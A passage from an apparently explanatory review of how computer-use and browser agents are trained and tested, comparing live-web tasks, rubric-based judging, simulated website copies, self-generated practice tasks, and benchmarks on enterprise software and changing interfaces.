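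Browser Use turns these submissions into environments by merging near-duplicates, sampling the rest, and discarding tasks that are too easy, too vague or unsafe to repeat. It replaces personal details with those of an invented person. A cheap model then attempts each remaining task up to eight times, and a stronger model tries those the cheap one never solves, to separate hard tasks from impossible ones. About 5% of the sampled tasks pass these filters.

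The reward comes from a rubric, a list of separate requirements with weights that add up to 100. At first, a judge read one attempt at a time and revised the rubric after each. This failed because the judge could add an agent's false claim to the rubric as a fact, such as the claim that a page had seven listings, and later correct answers would then lose points. On hard tasks, the judge was still changing 59% of rubrics in the ninth round.

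Browser Use now runs nine models twice on each task and gives all 18 attempts to one agent, which writes the rubric and checks its facts on the live site. Regrading the same recording changes fewer than 1% of the verdicts on individual requirements. This measures consistency, and a rubric containing a wrong fact could be just as consistent. Yue recognises that danger, and the dated checks on the live site reduce it, but the post gives no figure for how often the final scores agree with human graders.

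The opposing argument, for training on copies of websites, is that agents need somewhere safe and repeatable to practise. Amazon AGI Lab warns that a half-trained agent on the open web might buy a $5,000 item. Pandya and colleagues accept slightly less surface realism in exchange for exact resets and rewards. They support this choice by showing improvement on live sites without any live training data, and the replica experiment in *Fara-1.5* provides stronger evidence. Amazon AGI Lab offers reasons and practical experience, but no live-site score for an agent trained in its copies.

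There are good arguments for both live tasks and simulated copies. Browser Use can point out that a 30.6-point gain on Echoverse's tasks shrank to three to eight points on live ones. Even Amazon AGI Lab, which defends copies, warns that agents trained on oversimplified sites fail when they meet real-world noise. Defenders of copies can answer that Browser Use leaves out the hardest problem. Its filters remove purchases, form submissions and tasks that depend on a user's account, which mock applications were built to teach. Live tasks also go out of date. According to Yuan and colleagues, nearly half of the tasks in Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark, were obsolete within two years.

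Browser Use's argument is convincing for finding information on public sites, because the agent changes nothing that needs resetting and meets real pop-ups and clutter. It is less clear that the method can supply enough attempts for reinforcement learning. Browser Use ran 18 attempts per task to build each rubric, whereas the Echoverse run used 6,400 rollouts and a large run uses millions. Websites would probably block traffic on that scale. Yue's post describes environments for training but reports no agent trained in them. For work behind a login, copies of the software or a vendor's own test accounts seem to be the only practical choices.

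### Ways to narrow the gap

Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 on recordings from both the live web (60.0% of the training data) and six synthetic applications (12.8%). Most of the remaining data covers form-filling, conversation with users and locating buttons. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% on WebVoyager and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 71.5% and 43.4% for the Echoverse model of the same size in the hosted browser. Pandya and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, since the Fara models were trained on far more varied data. Even so, the 20-point gap on Online-Mind2Web suggests that models learn a good deal from live sites that they don't learn from mock worlds.

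The synthetic training data seems to help with tasks behind a login. Fara-7B, the previous model, trained only on the open web and scored 18.8% on new tasks in the six synthetic applications, while the new 9-billion-parameter model scored 71.8%. Awadallah and colleagues take this as evidence that open-web training transfers poorly to such applications. But they had also trained Fara-7B to stop before any irreversible action, so it would have failed many of these tasks even if it was otherwise able to complete them. The two models also differ in size and starting point. The comparison therefore exaggerates how poorly open-web training transfers.

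A trainer can also let the agent practise on the particular program it will use. Xue and colleagues' method, ACuRL, does this without human-written tasks or demonstrations. The agent first explores the program freely, and GPT-5 uses the record of that exploration to write 256 practice tasks. A model judge supplies the rewards. After each round, GPT-5 makes harder versions of the tasks the agent has mastered and splits the ones the agent can't do into smaller steps.

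Xue and colleagues trained a separate copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on each of six desktop programs, then tested every copy on all six. The last column below shows the average score of the five copies trained on other programs.

| Program tested | Before training | After practice on this program | After practice on another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (presentations) | 31.1% | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
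| Writer (documents) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% | 24.2% | 18.0% |

In every row, agents did better after practising on the program being tested than after practising elsewhere, so they adapted to specific software. Xue and colleagues summarise the gains as 4 to 22%, although the gain on Calc was only 2.5 points. The largest gain was on Thunderbird, where the scores are consistent with a test of only 15 tasks, so it amounts to about three tasks. Agents that had never practised on Thunderbird achieved more than a third of that gain.

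Revising the tasks between rounds was important. On Impress, an agent that kept practising the first round's tasks reached 34.0% and then fell to 32.6%, while an agent given new tasks reached 40.7%.

The method needs no human data, but it needs a program the agent can explore without doing harm. All six ran in sandboxes, where the judge could compare the program's state before and after each attempt. A company could do the same with a test copy of its own software. On a live service with real customers, it would not normally be possible to explore freely or compare states.

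Trainers can instead vary the interface so that the agent doesn't learn a single layout. The Echoverse worlds with many date pickers and filters do this, and practice on them also improved results on live sites. Yuan and colleagues automatically add pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and delays to generated websites. They built these sites to test agents, but trainers could add the same disturbances to practice software. To find out whether this helps, trainers could train one copy of an agent with the disturbances and one without, then test both on live sites.

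### Enterprise software and new versions

Companies that buy computer-use agents mostly want them to operate business software, but few tests use real business products. *SCUBA* (2025) has 300 tasks on Salesforce, a widely used platform for managing customer records, based on interviews with its users. Without demonstrations, agents built on open models, including some that did well on OSWorld, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, while those built on closed models completed up to 39%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but they show that an agent could do well on OSWorld and still fail most tasks in an unfamiliar business product.

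*UI-CUBE* (2025) includes workflows from products such as SAP and Workday and repeats tests at different screen resolutions. Its developers also tested their own agent on it, so they have an interest in the result. Like *SCUBA* and *SaaS-Bench*, it measures how well agents do on business software, but none of the three compares an agent before and after practice on a mock version of the same product, the comparison a buyer of mock applications would most want to see.

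Such a comparison could use the software's own records instead of screenshots. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext, and used programs to check the results against the records on each running platform. The study mainly concerns agents that type commands, but the same checks would work for agents that click. A customer with administrator access to a test account can often read records that an outside tester can't see, so the hidden database is a problem mostly on public sites and other people's accounts.

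There is even less evidence about how agents perform when a product changes. The nearest test is *TimeWarp* (2026), which gives mock wiki, news and shopping sites six interfaces each, modelled on different periods of web design. The tasks and data stay the same, so any change in an agent's score comes from the interface. *TimeWarp* also trains agents to imitate successful recordings from several versions. Its sites are still sandboxes, and a design from another period may be easier or harder to handle than a routine update to a payroll system. There seem to be no published tests of the same agent on a live product before and after a real update, although a software vendor could run one at every release with a test account and an existing set of tasks.
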